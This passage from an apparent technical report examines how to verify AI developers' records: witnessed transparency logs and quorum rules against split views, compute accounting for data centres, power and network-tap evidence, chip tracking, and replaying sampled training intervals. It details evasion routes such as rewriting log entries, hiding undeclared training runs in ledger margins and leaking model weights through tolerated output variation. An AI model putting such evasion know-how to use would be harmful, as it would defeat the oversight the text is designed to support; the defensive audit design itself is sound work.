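The vendor can also change earlier entries until someone outside has a copy of the root. Suppose it publishes a root on the last day of each month, and on the 3rd a test finds that a model can solve 40 of 100 dangerous tasks. For the next four weeks, the vendor and the developer can replace that entry with a lower score, rebuild the tree and publish the new root. Every later proof will pass.

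If the vendor publishes a root every hour, the parties can rewrite an entry undetected for at most an hour. In general, this window is at most the interval T between published roots, and it averages T/2 if entries arrive evenly.

In Certificate Transparency, a log operator promises to add each certificate within a stated maximum delay, but may also serve a signed root as old as that delay. Laurie and colleagues conclude that a false certificate can therefore be in use for twice the maximum delay before anyone can audit it.

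Frequent publication forces a developer that wants to falsify an entry to do so within the hour, before it knows whether the next run will do better or which records an auditor will request. Any later false entry must also be consistent with everything already published. Frequent publication is therefore most useful against a cover-up that begins after bad news. It does little against a fraud planned before the run, because the developer can publish false entries from the start.

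Signed roots are small enough to publish often. In one design, each is 112 bytes, so a year of hourly roots is just under a megabyte. But each root discloses the number of entries in the log, which competitors could use to infer how busy the developer is. The developer could hide the true number by adding dummy entries.

The vendor also needs somewhere to publish its log's roots. *Mandato* periodically sends them to an outside timestamping service. If that service is qualified under EU law, courts must presume that the timestamped data is intact unless someone shows otherwise. *Agent Flight Recorder* writes its roots to a blockchain. Either method shows that a root existed by a certain time, but not that the vendor has only one log.

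### Two histories from one vendor

A vendor could keep two conflicting logs and show them to different parties, which is called a split view or equivocation. Suppose a job used 1,200 chip-hours and the developer wants the regulator to see 900. The compute provider knows the true figure, so the vendor shows it a log with 1,200 and shows the regulator a log with 900. Each log has its own valid signed roots, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs.

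Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks do not stop split views and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work. The consistency proofs still make split views harder to sustain. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a reader accepts only logs that extend what it has already seen, so a vendor that lies to one reader once must maintain a separate history for that reader indefinitely. The vendor will be caught if it ever mixes up its readers, or if two of them compare what they have seen.

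The strength of the evidence depends on what the readers kept. If they hold signed roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, a judge can convict the vendor from the two signed roots alone. If one root covers 600 entries and the other 800, the roots will differ even if the vendor only added entries. A reader with a full copy of the 800 entries can prove a conflict by showing that they produce the 800-entry root but that the first 600 do not produce the 600-entry root. Readers who kept only the roots have to ask the vendor for a consistency proof. If the vendor offers excuses instead, the readers can only suspect it, as with a silent node in PeerReview. At least one reader should therefore keep all the entries, or their hashes.

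Engineers use the term "gossip" for the exchange of roots between readers. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues wrote in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that gossip had hardly been deployed in the real world. They attributed this to proposals that required blockchains, communication among many participants, or major changes to internet infrastructure.

Gossip would be easier in an AI audit, since a regulator, an auditor and a compute provider could email each other the latest root every day. But it works only among readers who take part honestly. In the chip-hour example, if the compute provider is colluding, it can falsely tell the regulator that their roots match.

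Hof and Carle's design does not require readers to contact one another. The log operator submits each root to a log run by someone else, where any reader can look it up. To maintain a split view, the operator would need the other log's operator to keep two histories as well.

### The quorum condition

Gossip detects a split view after the fact, but readers can prevent one by refusing any root that lacks countersignatures from enough witnesses. These witnesses do less than those in PeerReview, which replay a node's whole log. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a countersignature means that the witness has verified that the root is consistent, so the log has only grown. One countersignature cannot rule out a split view, because the witness can check only the roots it has seen, but several countersignatures together can.

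Let N be the number of witnesses, q the number of countersignatures a reader requires, and f the number of witnesses that collude with the vendor. Suppose two conflicting roots have q countersignatures each. That makes 2q countersignatures from only N witnesses, so at least 2q − N witnesses must have signed both roots. An honest witness never signs both, because neither log extends the other. The vendor therefore cannot obtain both sets of countersignatures if

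2q − N > f.

If a root needs signatures from seven of nine witnesses, two conflicting roots can both qualify only if at least 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 witnesses sign both. Five colluding witnesses are enough, because the vendor can show one root to two of the four honest witnesses and the other root to the remaining two, giving each root seven signatures.

Witnesses can also do damage by withholding signatures. If three of the nine do not sign, the six remaining signatures are too few for any reader to accept a new root. A group of four can therefore stop the log, even though it is too small to create a split view. The table shows how this trade-off changes with q for nine witnesses.

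| Countersignatures required (q) | Fewest witnesses who must sign both roots | Most colluders that still cannot split the log | Most silent witnesses the log can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

To withstand f dishonest witnesses whether they lie or stay silent, the log needs both q ≤ N − f and 2q − N > f, which is possible only if N > 3f. In this stricter sense, a log with nine witnesses can withstand two dishonest ones, and a log with ten can withstand three. Ford's five-of-seven scheme for acknowledging submissions can also withstand two.

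An AI audit should probably set q high, because everyone can see that a log has stopped, whereas a split view may go unnoticed for years. But the rules then must not treat a stalled log as vendor misconduct, or a few hostile witnesses could frame the vendor by not signing.

### Two witness systems

Meiklejohn and colleagues turned the quorum condition into a protocol in which the witnesses never have to talk to each other:

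1. The vendor sends each new signed root to all the witnesses.
2. A witness that is online checks the vendor's signature and replies with the latest root it has stored.
3. The vendor sends a consistency proof from that root to the new one.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new root. If not, it can pass both roots and the proof to an auditor.
5. A reader asks the witnesses for their recent roots, which they sign, and accepts the latest root that at least q of them have signed.

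An invalid proof in step 4 does not show that the vendor did anything wrong, because the vendor signs its roots but not its proofs, and the witness could have fabricated it. The auditor would have to ask the vendor for a valid proof and see whether it can supply one.

The researchers also calculated how often honest witnesses must be online if the dishonest ones ignore every request. In a large group, honest witnesses must be online about 69% of the time if an eighth of the members are dishonest, and about 88% if a quarter are. When the dishonest share is close to a third, the requirement reaches 100%, a level of uptime they consider unrealistic.

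They tested the protocol in a simulation on one workstation, adding a delay of 100 milliseconds to each message. In a set-up modelled on Certificate Transparency, with an eighth of the witnesses dishonest and a minimum uptime of 99%, a new root won enough support in about half a second. With a quarter dishonest and a minimum uptime of 90%, this took about three seconds because the log server had to retry. Network delay accounted for nearly all of the time, so the cryptography itself takes little computing time. The simulation did not test whether nine real organisations would keep their servers running for years.

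The security proof applies to readers who consult the same set of witnesses. If a regulator relied on one set and a developer's customers on another, the vendor could show each set a different log, and no honest witness would see both. An audit regime would therefore need a single published list of witnesses. That list would change over the life of an AI audit as organisations close, merge or lose interest, and Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open how to handle such changes. Individual readers can still add their own conditions, such as a regulator requiring that one of the seven countersignatures come from its own server.

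With thousands of witnesses, collecting and checking separate signatures becomes too slow. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, built CoSi for groups of this size. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree, passes each statement down it, and combines their signatures into one. The combined signature is about 100 bytes, and a reader can check it almost as quickly as an ordinary signature. It also lists the absent witnesses, so a few offline servers do not block everyone else.

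In tests of CoSi with simulated round-trip delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to the Certificate Transparency server took a 315-line code change. Syta and colleagues calculate that if more than 3,000 participants check each entry, up to 1,000 colluders cannot rewrite the log or split it into conflicting copies, under the rule that the total number of participants must exceed three times the number of colluders.

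An AI audit is unlikely to find 3,000 willing witnesses. It could more plausibly recruit about ten from among regulators, universities, civil-society groups and rival developers, and the simpler protocol is sufficient for a group that small. The protection depends on how many independent parties control the signing keys. If five of nine witnesses ran their servers with one cloud company that could copy their keys, that company could split the log by itself. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) discusses running witnesses on processors that shield a program from the machine's owner, which would reduce this risk but make the scheme depend on the chip's manufacturer.

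### What witnesses can and cannot notice

Besides checking that a log has grown, witnesses could reject timestamps far from the actual time, as Syta and colleagues suggest. This stops a vendor from signing a root today and dating it last March. Syta and colleagues also suggest that witnesses check that each version number of a program has only one official file. For an evaluation log, the equivalent would be to check that each test of each model version has only one result, unless a later entry is marked as a correction. But a witness can check this only if it can read the entries, and developers will not want rivals reading their test results. A government laboratory might be allowed to read them, but the other witnesses would then have to trust it.

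Syta and colleagues argue that even witnesses that check very little deter attackers. An attacker who steals a vendor's key, or forces the vendor to use it, can no longer secretly show one victim a false statement without controlling enough witnesses. Otherwise, the attacker must submit the statement to honest witnesses, who may publish it.

That helps only if somebody reads what the witnesses publish. Hof and Carle describe an attack in which a dishonest archive follows every rule. It logs a version of a program with a back door, gives it to one victim, and immediately logs a clean version that everyone else installs. The bad version remains in the log, but hardly anyone has a reason to look at it. A developer could do the same with a model by logging a version with weaker safeguards, serving it to one customer for an afternoon, and then logging the normal version.

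Hof and Carle's remedy is to release updates on a fixed schedule, or to raise an alarm when two come in quick succession. They tested their system on more than 3,000 real Debian updates from a two-year period and found many irregularities.

### Applications to AI records

Most compute records and evaluation logs are confidential, unlike web certificates. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) dealt with a similar problem in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*, which covers police requests for phone records and researchers' use of medical records. They built two prototypes, one on the Hyperledger Fabric blockchain and one on Trillian, an open-source generalisation of Certificate Transparency. Individuals can find the requests that concern them, outsiders cannot link one entry to another, and anyone can check the auditor's published statistics. These features would suit an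 AI audit, where each evaluator needs to find its own results without seeing anyone else's. Omissions are a danger here too, since a dishonest provider would try to hand over data without logging it.

Most of the 2026 proposals concern AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies a log in the style of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions at the operating-system level, and claims to be the first to do so. *NovaFabric* (2026) gives each customer a separate log of agent runs and adopts witness countersigning from Syta and colleagues. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a working system that records individual policy decisions, such as whether to allow a request. The system has no public log, gossip or witnesses, and the paper calls it only a local evidence mechanism. *CLL* (2026), a draft internet specification, defines a log for records of any kind, and witnesses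 other than the operator verify its signed roots.

| Work | What goes into the log | Protection against conflicting copies |
|---|---|---|
| *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* | Policy decisions | None |
| *Mandato* | Decisions on agents' requests | Outside timestamps, which do not rule out a second log |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Agent events | Roots on a blockchain |
| *HANSARD* | Agents' calls, messages and memory changes | Roots in a separate transparency log |
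| *NovaFabric* | Agent runs | Witnesses |
| *CLL* | Any records | Witnesses |

A blockchain or a separate log protects readers only if they know which account to check. If the vendor can publish roots for two logs under two accounts, each reader will find a root that matches the copy they were given. The audit rules would have to name one account and treat roots published under any other as invalid.

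Evaluation logs and compute records have received less attention. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends an append-only log with consistency proofs for its signed scoring records. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, come closest to compute records with a hash-linked archive of 240 chip-performance measurements. Every figure in their paper carries the hash of its underlying record, so a reader can recompute the figure offline and trace it to the original measurement. When they moved to a new device, its record included the hash of the previous record, so the archive could only grow. But they demonstrated the archive on their own measurements, which no second company had an interest in falsifying.

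Checkers that share a weakness can all miss the same forgery. In Alpay and Başaran's system, several devices can test the same result using random-looking numbers. When these numbers were fixed in advance, a forger who knew them got a half-wrong result past four identical checkers at once. Deriving the numbers from the claimed result prevented this, because nobody could know them beforehand. Nine log witnesses that all run the same software could similarly share a flaw, and one mistake would then count as nine independent approvals under the quorum condition.

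These AI systems are designs and research prototypes. *HANSARD* is a reference architecture, and the grant-scoring log is a recommendation. *Agent Flight Recorder* and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* include measurements of working software. By contrast, Certificate Transparency covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any major AI developer publishes witnessed roots of its compute records or evaluation logs. Judging by the 315 lines that CoSi needed, writing the software would be easier than recruiting the witnesses, paying for their servers and persuading developers to submit their records.

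## Accounting for all the computation in a data centre

Witnesses can stop a logging vendor from rewriting a compute record, but they cannot find a training run that nobody logged. Such a run still uses chips, power and time, which are all limited in a data centre. An auditor who knows the totals can subtract the uses that the operator declares and ask what happened to the rest, a method called compute accounting. The method requires an estimate of how much computation a run needed, which an auditor can make from the hardware or the model.

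### Two estimates of one training run

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. In practice it is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

The model estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

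C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model reads. For each token, the chips do about six operations per parameter, of which about two make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four work out how to adjust the parameter. This rule suits a dense transformer, a common design for language models in which every token passes through every parameter. Some large models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. The rule also leaves out the computation spent on failed attempts and on generating text that a model uses in its own training.

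Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The job log lists 10,000 chips for 52 days, or about 4.5 million seconds. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hardware estimate is 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the model estimate.

The auditor can now ask whether the developer trained on 30 trillion tokens, used the chips for a second model half the time, or reached a utilisation of only 20%. Repeated operations could also explain part of the gap. Baker and colleagues distinguish model utilisation, which counts each distinct operation once, from hardware utilisation, which also counts repeats. If the 40% was hardware utilisation and the chips did 1.5 operations for every distinct one, the hardware estimate falls to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is still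 a third above the declared figure.

The auditor can therefore use a mismatch to decide where to look, but it does not show that anyone lied. A match does not clear the developer either, because the developer or its suppliers report nearly all the inputs.

| Input | Who usually reports it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Compute provider | Count them and test that they work |
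| Peak speed | Chip manufacturer | Measure a reference chip |
| Utilisation | Developer | Compare with similar runs, or model the run |
| Time | Compute provider's job logs and bills | Compare with power readings |
| Parameters | Developer | Count them in the saved model |
| Training tokens | Developer | Repeat parts of the training |

The comparison still makes lying harder. A developer that reports half its training tokens must also report half the utilisation, or persuade the provider to alter the job log. A claim of 20% utilisation would look odd, since Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach around 50%, but it could still be true. They say utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, which makes it the easiest of the six inputs to misstate.

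### The ledger for a whole site

Compute accounting extends this comparison from one run to everything a data centre does. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did and lets a verifier check the entries. It then argues that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation:

remainder = capacity − verified uses

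Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, its capacity for a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds is

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

If the operator accounts for 99% of this, the missing 1% is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the missing 1% could include a run above that threshold. It is too small to include a run above the 10²⁶ operations that California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses to define a frontier model. Both laws allow runs above their thresholds but impose duties on the developer, such as notifying the European Commission under the AI Act, so the misconduct to look for is a large run that the developer never declared.

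A ledger for this site might look like this, with invented entries.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 876.0 | 1.26 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared training runs | 350.0 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Serving models to customers | 400.0 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Research experiments | 70.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Idle time and repairs | 47.2 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ (not performed) |
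| Remainder | 8.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The remainder equals 1,000 chips working all year, or the whole site working for less than four days. But an auditor who checked only the remainder would miss better places to hide computation. If nobody checks that the chips reported as idle were idle, they could have done almost seven runs of 10²⁵ operations each. The experiments are also hard to check because there may be thousands of them, each too small to matter alone.

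An operator can also exaggerate how long a genuine job took. At a declared utilisation of 40%, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared training runs account for 350 million chip-hours. If the actual utilisation was 41%, the runs took only 341.5 million. That leaves 8.5 million chip-hours for a secret run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the ledger would show no gap. At an actual utilisation of 50%, the operator could hide ten times as many operations.

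Baker and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by assuming that every declared job ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The auditor assumes a utilisation at the high end of what is plausible, so that an operator cannot explain extra chip-hours by claiming its utilisation was low. This leaves an honest operator whose utilisation really was low with chip-hours it cannot account for. If it reached 40% and the auditor assumes 50%, the shortfall is 70 million chip-hours, or 8% of the site's total.

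The ledger can omit chips that could not take part in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the connections around a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the rest of the site. The link would carry enough data to answer customers' questions in text, but not the much larger updates that chips must exchange when they train a model together. An inspector would then check the cables instead of every job. If the rule concerns training, this could remove from the ledger above much of the 400 million chip-hours that the operator spent serving customers.

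### Where the evidence comes from

Each entry in the ledger needs evidence, preferably from someone other than the operator. There are four main kinds.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who could falsify it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and billing logs | Chip-hours assigned to each job or customer | The provider, alone or with the developer | Logs are routine, but audits of them are new |
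| On-chip records | The code and data that each chip ran | The chip's maker, or anyone who extracts its signing key | Limited versions exist, which skilled attackers could probably break |
| Network taps | Data that enters or leaves a site, or passes between chips | An operator that sends data around the tap or hides it in ordinary traffic | Ordinary taps are on sale, but nobody has validated the design for distrustful parties |
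| Power and other physical sensors | Energy use and other traces of activity | An operator with a hidden power supply or access to the sensor | Meters are routine, but converting readings into operations is difficult |

Billing logs are the easiest place to start, because cloud companies normally charge by the chip-hour. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate the method as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive, and expect it could be in use within about a year. But a log of chip-hours does not show what the customer ran, and a provider that colludes with the customer can change the log and the bill together.

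When the developer owns the data centre, there may be no bill from another company, so an auditor could turn to the developer's accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the cash flows add up and whether the declared uses make commercial sense. An AI company that said it had used $1 billion worth of computation for weather simulations would need to explain why. They consider such checks useful only as supplements, because a determined company can forge the paperwork.

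On-chip records would give the most detail. Many chips already have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues outline how this software could sign a certificate for each job and prevent the operator from deleting or skipping certificates. The ledger would then rely on these hardware attestations, so the auditor would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. The security record of such features is also poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

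Network taps avoid this dependence on the chips being monitored. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in the fields or the timing.
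2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator stores the data.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared jobs would have produced it.

The auditor and the operator do not have to trust each other's electronics. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's device sends. When the gateway needs random numbers to overwrite the spare fields, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

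This gateway aims to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out, on the reasoning that a model nobody outside can copy or use is of little value. It would not detect the run itself. The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the model's answers. A checker who repeats the computation may not get exactly the same text, because of small rounding differences, and so has to tolerate some variation. They estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

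That worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the operator controls all the answers. Making the computation exactly repeatable would stop most of the leak. Faked hardware failures could leak only about a thousand bits a day. The scheme also assumes that the operator has no other way to send data out, such as a radio transmitter or a signal along the power lines, so guards and sensors would have to rule those out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team, and say the design still needs testing on real equipment.

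Verifiers could look for undeclared work more directly by using taps inside the data centre to sample the data that chips send each other. Baker and colleagues warn that capturing all of this traffic would require redesigning proprietary hardware close to the chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests drawing a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips and tapping only the links that cross it. This suits chips that run models for customers, but for training the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster.

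Cankaya also describes a test that could help check the idle entry in the ledger. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable positions. A machine that returns the right data quickly enough must still be holding all of it, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. But nobody has shown that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network, so a neighbouring machine might be able to supply the data instead.

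### Turning power into operations

Power readings appeal to auditors because computation always uses energy. Baker and colleagues estimate the operations performed between times a and b as

operations = ∫ₐᵇ P(t) · η(t) dt,

where P(t) is now the power that the chips draw and η(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Meters can measure P well, but η depends on the type of arithmetic, how often the chips fetch data from memory, their clock speed and their temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

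One power reading can therefore fit several kinds of work, and an operator can use this to hide computation. In an example adapted from Baker and colleagues, on a given amount of energy, server A can do either 100 units of training or 200 units of customer service, and server B can do either 200 units of training or 100 units of service. The operator declares that A did 100 units of training and B did 100 units of service. In fact, each server did the work it was better at, so A did 200 units of service and B did 200 units of training, and the operator hid half of the work. The auditor could respond by requiring the declared assignment of work to servers to be roughly efficient.

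A detailed trace of power over time gives a better check than the total, because different jobs leave different patterns. An auditor could run the declared job on similar chips and compare the two traces. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could free up chip time by running a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its power pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to identify jobs from power alone when the operator is a state trying to cheat, though temporary access to the code would help.

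A few standard meters can measure a whole building's energy use, but the auditor must then subtract the energy used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip would be more precise, but might require changes to the servers and thousands of sensors per site. In either case, inspectors would need to look for unmetered cables and backup generators.

The four kinds of evidence are most useful when different parties control them. For example, a provider that deletes a job from its billing log still has to explain the energy the job used. Cankaya assumes a harder case, in which a government colludes with all of its country's companies. The billing log is then no longer independent evidence, and the auditor has to rely on taps and sensors that it can inspect itself. Cankaya also doubts that totals are enough, because an auditor can learn little from them about what a model was trained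 to do or who uses it. That objection is strong for rules about dangerous uses, but weaker for rules about the size of training runs, which concern totals.

### Why a gap is not proof

Honest operators will also have gaps in their ledgers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's Llama 3 figures that hardware fails unexpectedly about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 350 million chip-hours of training in the example would include about 7,000 failures. If each failure destroys five minutes of work on a 16,000-chip job, the losses total 9.3 million chip-hours, slightly more than the whole unexplained remainder.

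Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't by itself show whether the cause was cheating, a fault or a mistake by the checking software. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance how an investigation would proceed.

Those tests would also provide the margin that protects an honest operator. Let s be the standard deviation of the ledger's error, as a share of capacity, and suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the remainder exceeds 3s, an honest operator will trigger a false alarm in about one of every 740 audits. A regulator that audited 60 sites every month could expect about one false alarm a year.

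The margin also lets a cheat hide a run that fits inside it. A hidden run has a 95% chance of raising the alarm if it exceeds the margin by about 1.6s, which makes it about 4.6s in all. At the example site, 10²⁵ operations is 0.8% of a year's capacity, so s must be no more than 0.17% to give that chance of detecting a run of this size. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, s could be as high as 1.7%.

Meta's throughput moved by 1–2% over a day, so a precision of 0.17% looks out of reach for now. Daily swings partly cancel over a year, but a wrong assumption about utilisation biases every entry in the same direction, so those errors don't cancel. Compute accounting at a site of this size might therefore support a rule at 10²⁶, but not yet one at 10²⁵. A site ten times larger would need ten times the precision for the same rule. Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement in general terms. They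 aim to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, and think off-chip sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation.

Auditors can reduce the margin without being unfair. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what operators achieve in practice rather than on a theoretical maximum, and helping slow operators to improve. Carrying the remainder forward from one audit to the next would also help. If monthly errors are independent, their total over a year is about 3.5 times a typical month's error, while a run that hides the same small amount each month accumulates twelve times that amount.

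An alarm should begin an inquiry. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps, each more costly to the operator than the last:

- a request for clarification
- a closer investigation of the site or job in question
- access to information that the auditor would not normally see
- a temporary shutdown of some or all of the chips
- a partial penalty, to discourage a string of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish fully

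An operator with a large remainder is "suspected" rather than "exposed" in PeerReview's terms, and can clear itself by producing records for the missing chip-hours. If it never does, the rules could treat the gap as a record-keeping offence, like losing a log.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Even a perfect ledger covers only the site it describes. A developer could keep accurate accounts for its 100,000 declared chips and train the secret model in another building. At the speed and utilisation in the example, about 800 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, and 5,000 could do it in two months. The declared site might provide a hint, such as a model in use there whose training appears in no ledger, but the absence of hints would not prove that there was no other site. Better meters or more witnesses at the declared site would not change that.

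Secret data centres are difficult to find. Satellite images may reveal a large one, but Baker and colleagues note that an operator could put it underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since few companies make the chips. Inspectors would count the chips when they arrive at a data centre and use cameras to check that none leave.

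Avellar and Grunewald examine several ways of tracking chips for US export controls. One is to measure how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. This method reveals little while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. Another method is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a few chips chosen at random. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, though nobody yet uses either to verify compliance with export controls.

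Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the serial numbers would have concluded that every chip was in place, so Avellar and Grunewald advise testing that the machines work. A power meter might also have raised suspicion, since dummy servers do no computing.

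Chips sold before tracking began are even harder to account for. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could trace many of them afterwards, but probably not all. Employees who build or supply a hidden site may also report it. The number of untraced chips limits what a regulator can establish from the ledgers. Two thousand missing chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The regulator would have to add that to the remainders from all the declared sites before concluding that no secret run was possible.

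## Checking a declared training run by repeating parts of it

Compute accounting can show that a declared run used a plausible number of chip-hours, but not that the chips spent those hours on that run. An auditor can test this by repeating part of the declared computation and comparing the result with the record, a method called re-execution. Repeating all of it would take about as much compute as the original training, so most schemes repeat a random sample.

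At each training step, the developer's code measures the current model's errors on a batch of training data. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect those errors, and uses it to adjust the parameters. Someone who repeats the step with the same starting model, batch, code and settings should get the same adjusted model.

To repeat training steps from the same starting point, an auditor needs other saved state as well as the model's parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, also save the training code's running averages of past gradients, its position in the data and the step-size schedule, and the state of its random-number generator. If any of these is missing, the repeated steps can drift from the original even though the saved parameters look right.

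An audit then runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data in the order it will use them, the code, the settings and the initial model.
2. During training, it saves the complete state at regular intervals, say every 100 steps, and commits to each saved state.
3. After the last commitment, a random draw picks the intervals to check.
4. For each of these, the developer hands over the saved states at both ends and the data used in between.
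5. The auditor loads the first state, repeats the 100 steps and compares the result with the second state.

Each interval starts from the saved state that ended the previous one, so the saved states form a chain from the initial model to the finished one. A developer that departs from the declared training has to leave at least one interval that won't replay correctly, but it may need only one. Suppose it trains on forbidden data for a week between saved states 40 and 41, then carries on as declared. Every later interval will replay correctly, because each one follows from the altered state before it. The auditor can detect the forbidden training only by selecting the interval from 40 to 41 for replay, or by finding a week of unexplained chip-hours in the data centre's accounts.

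Jia and colleagues proposed keeping such records in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which checks for signs that a model has briefly memorised the data it has just seen. Other researchers have since shown that a dishonest trainer can forge evidence that passes early schemes of this kind.

### How many intervals to repeat

If a share p of the intervals in a long run is false, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is about

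(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of intervals are false, 300 checks miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, if a fraction p of intervals is false, about 3/p checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one, whether the run has 100,000 intervals or ten million.

A careful cheat will therefore falsify as few intervals as possible. If one interval in a run of 1,000 is false, a random sample of 300 different intervals has a 30% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the training to be 95% sure of finding it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also concludes that an attacker does best by concentrating changes in as few places as possible. Random checks work well against a provider that skips a tenth of the steps to save money, but poorly against a single deliberate substitution. The auditor can improve the odds by selecting some intervals on the basis of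 evidence instead of at random. For example, proof-of-learning prioritized intervals with the largest parameter changes, and a week of hidden training would probably produce a large change.

An honestly reported interval can also fail a check. If this happens 0.1% of the time, the probability that an honest developer fails at least one of 300 checks is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The auditor can reduce this risk by repeating each failed interval on another machine and counting only double failures. If the two errors are independent, a double failure happens once in a million checks, and the risk over 300 checks falls to about 0.03%.

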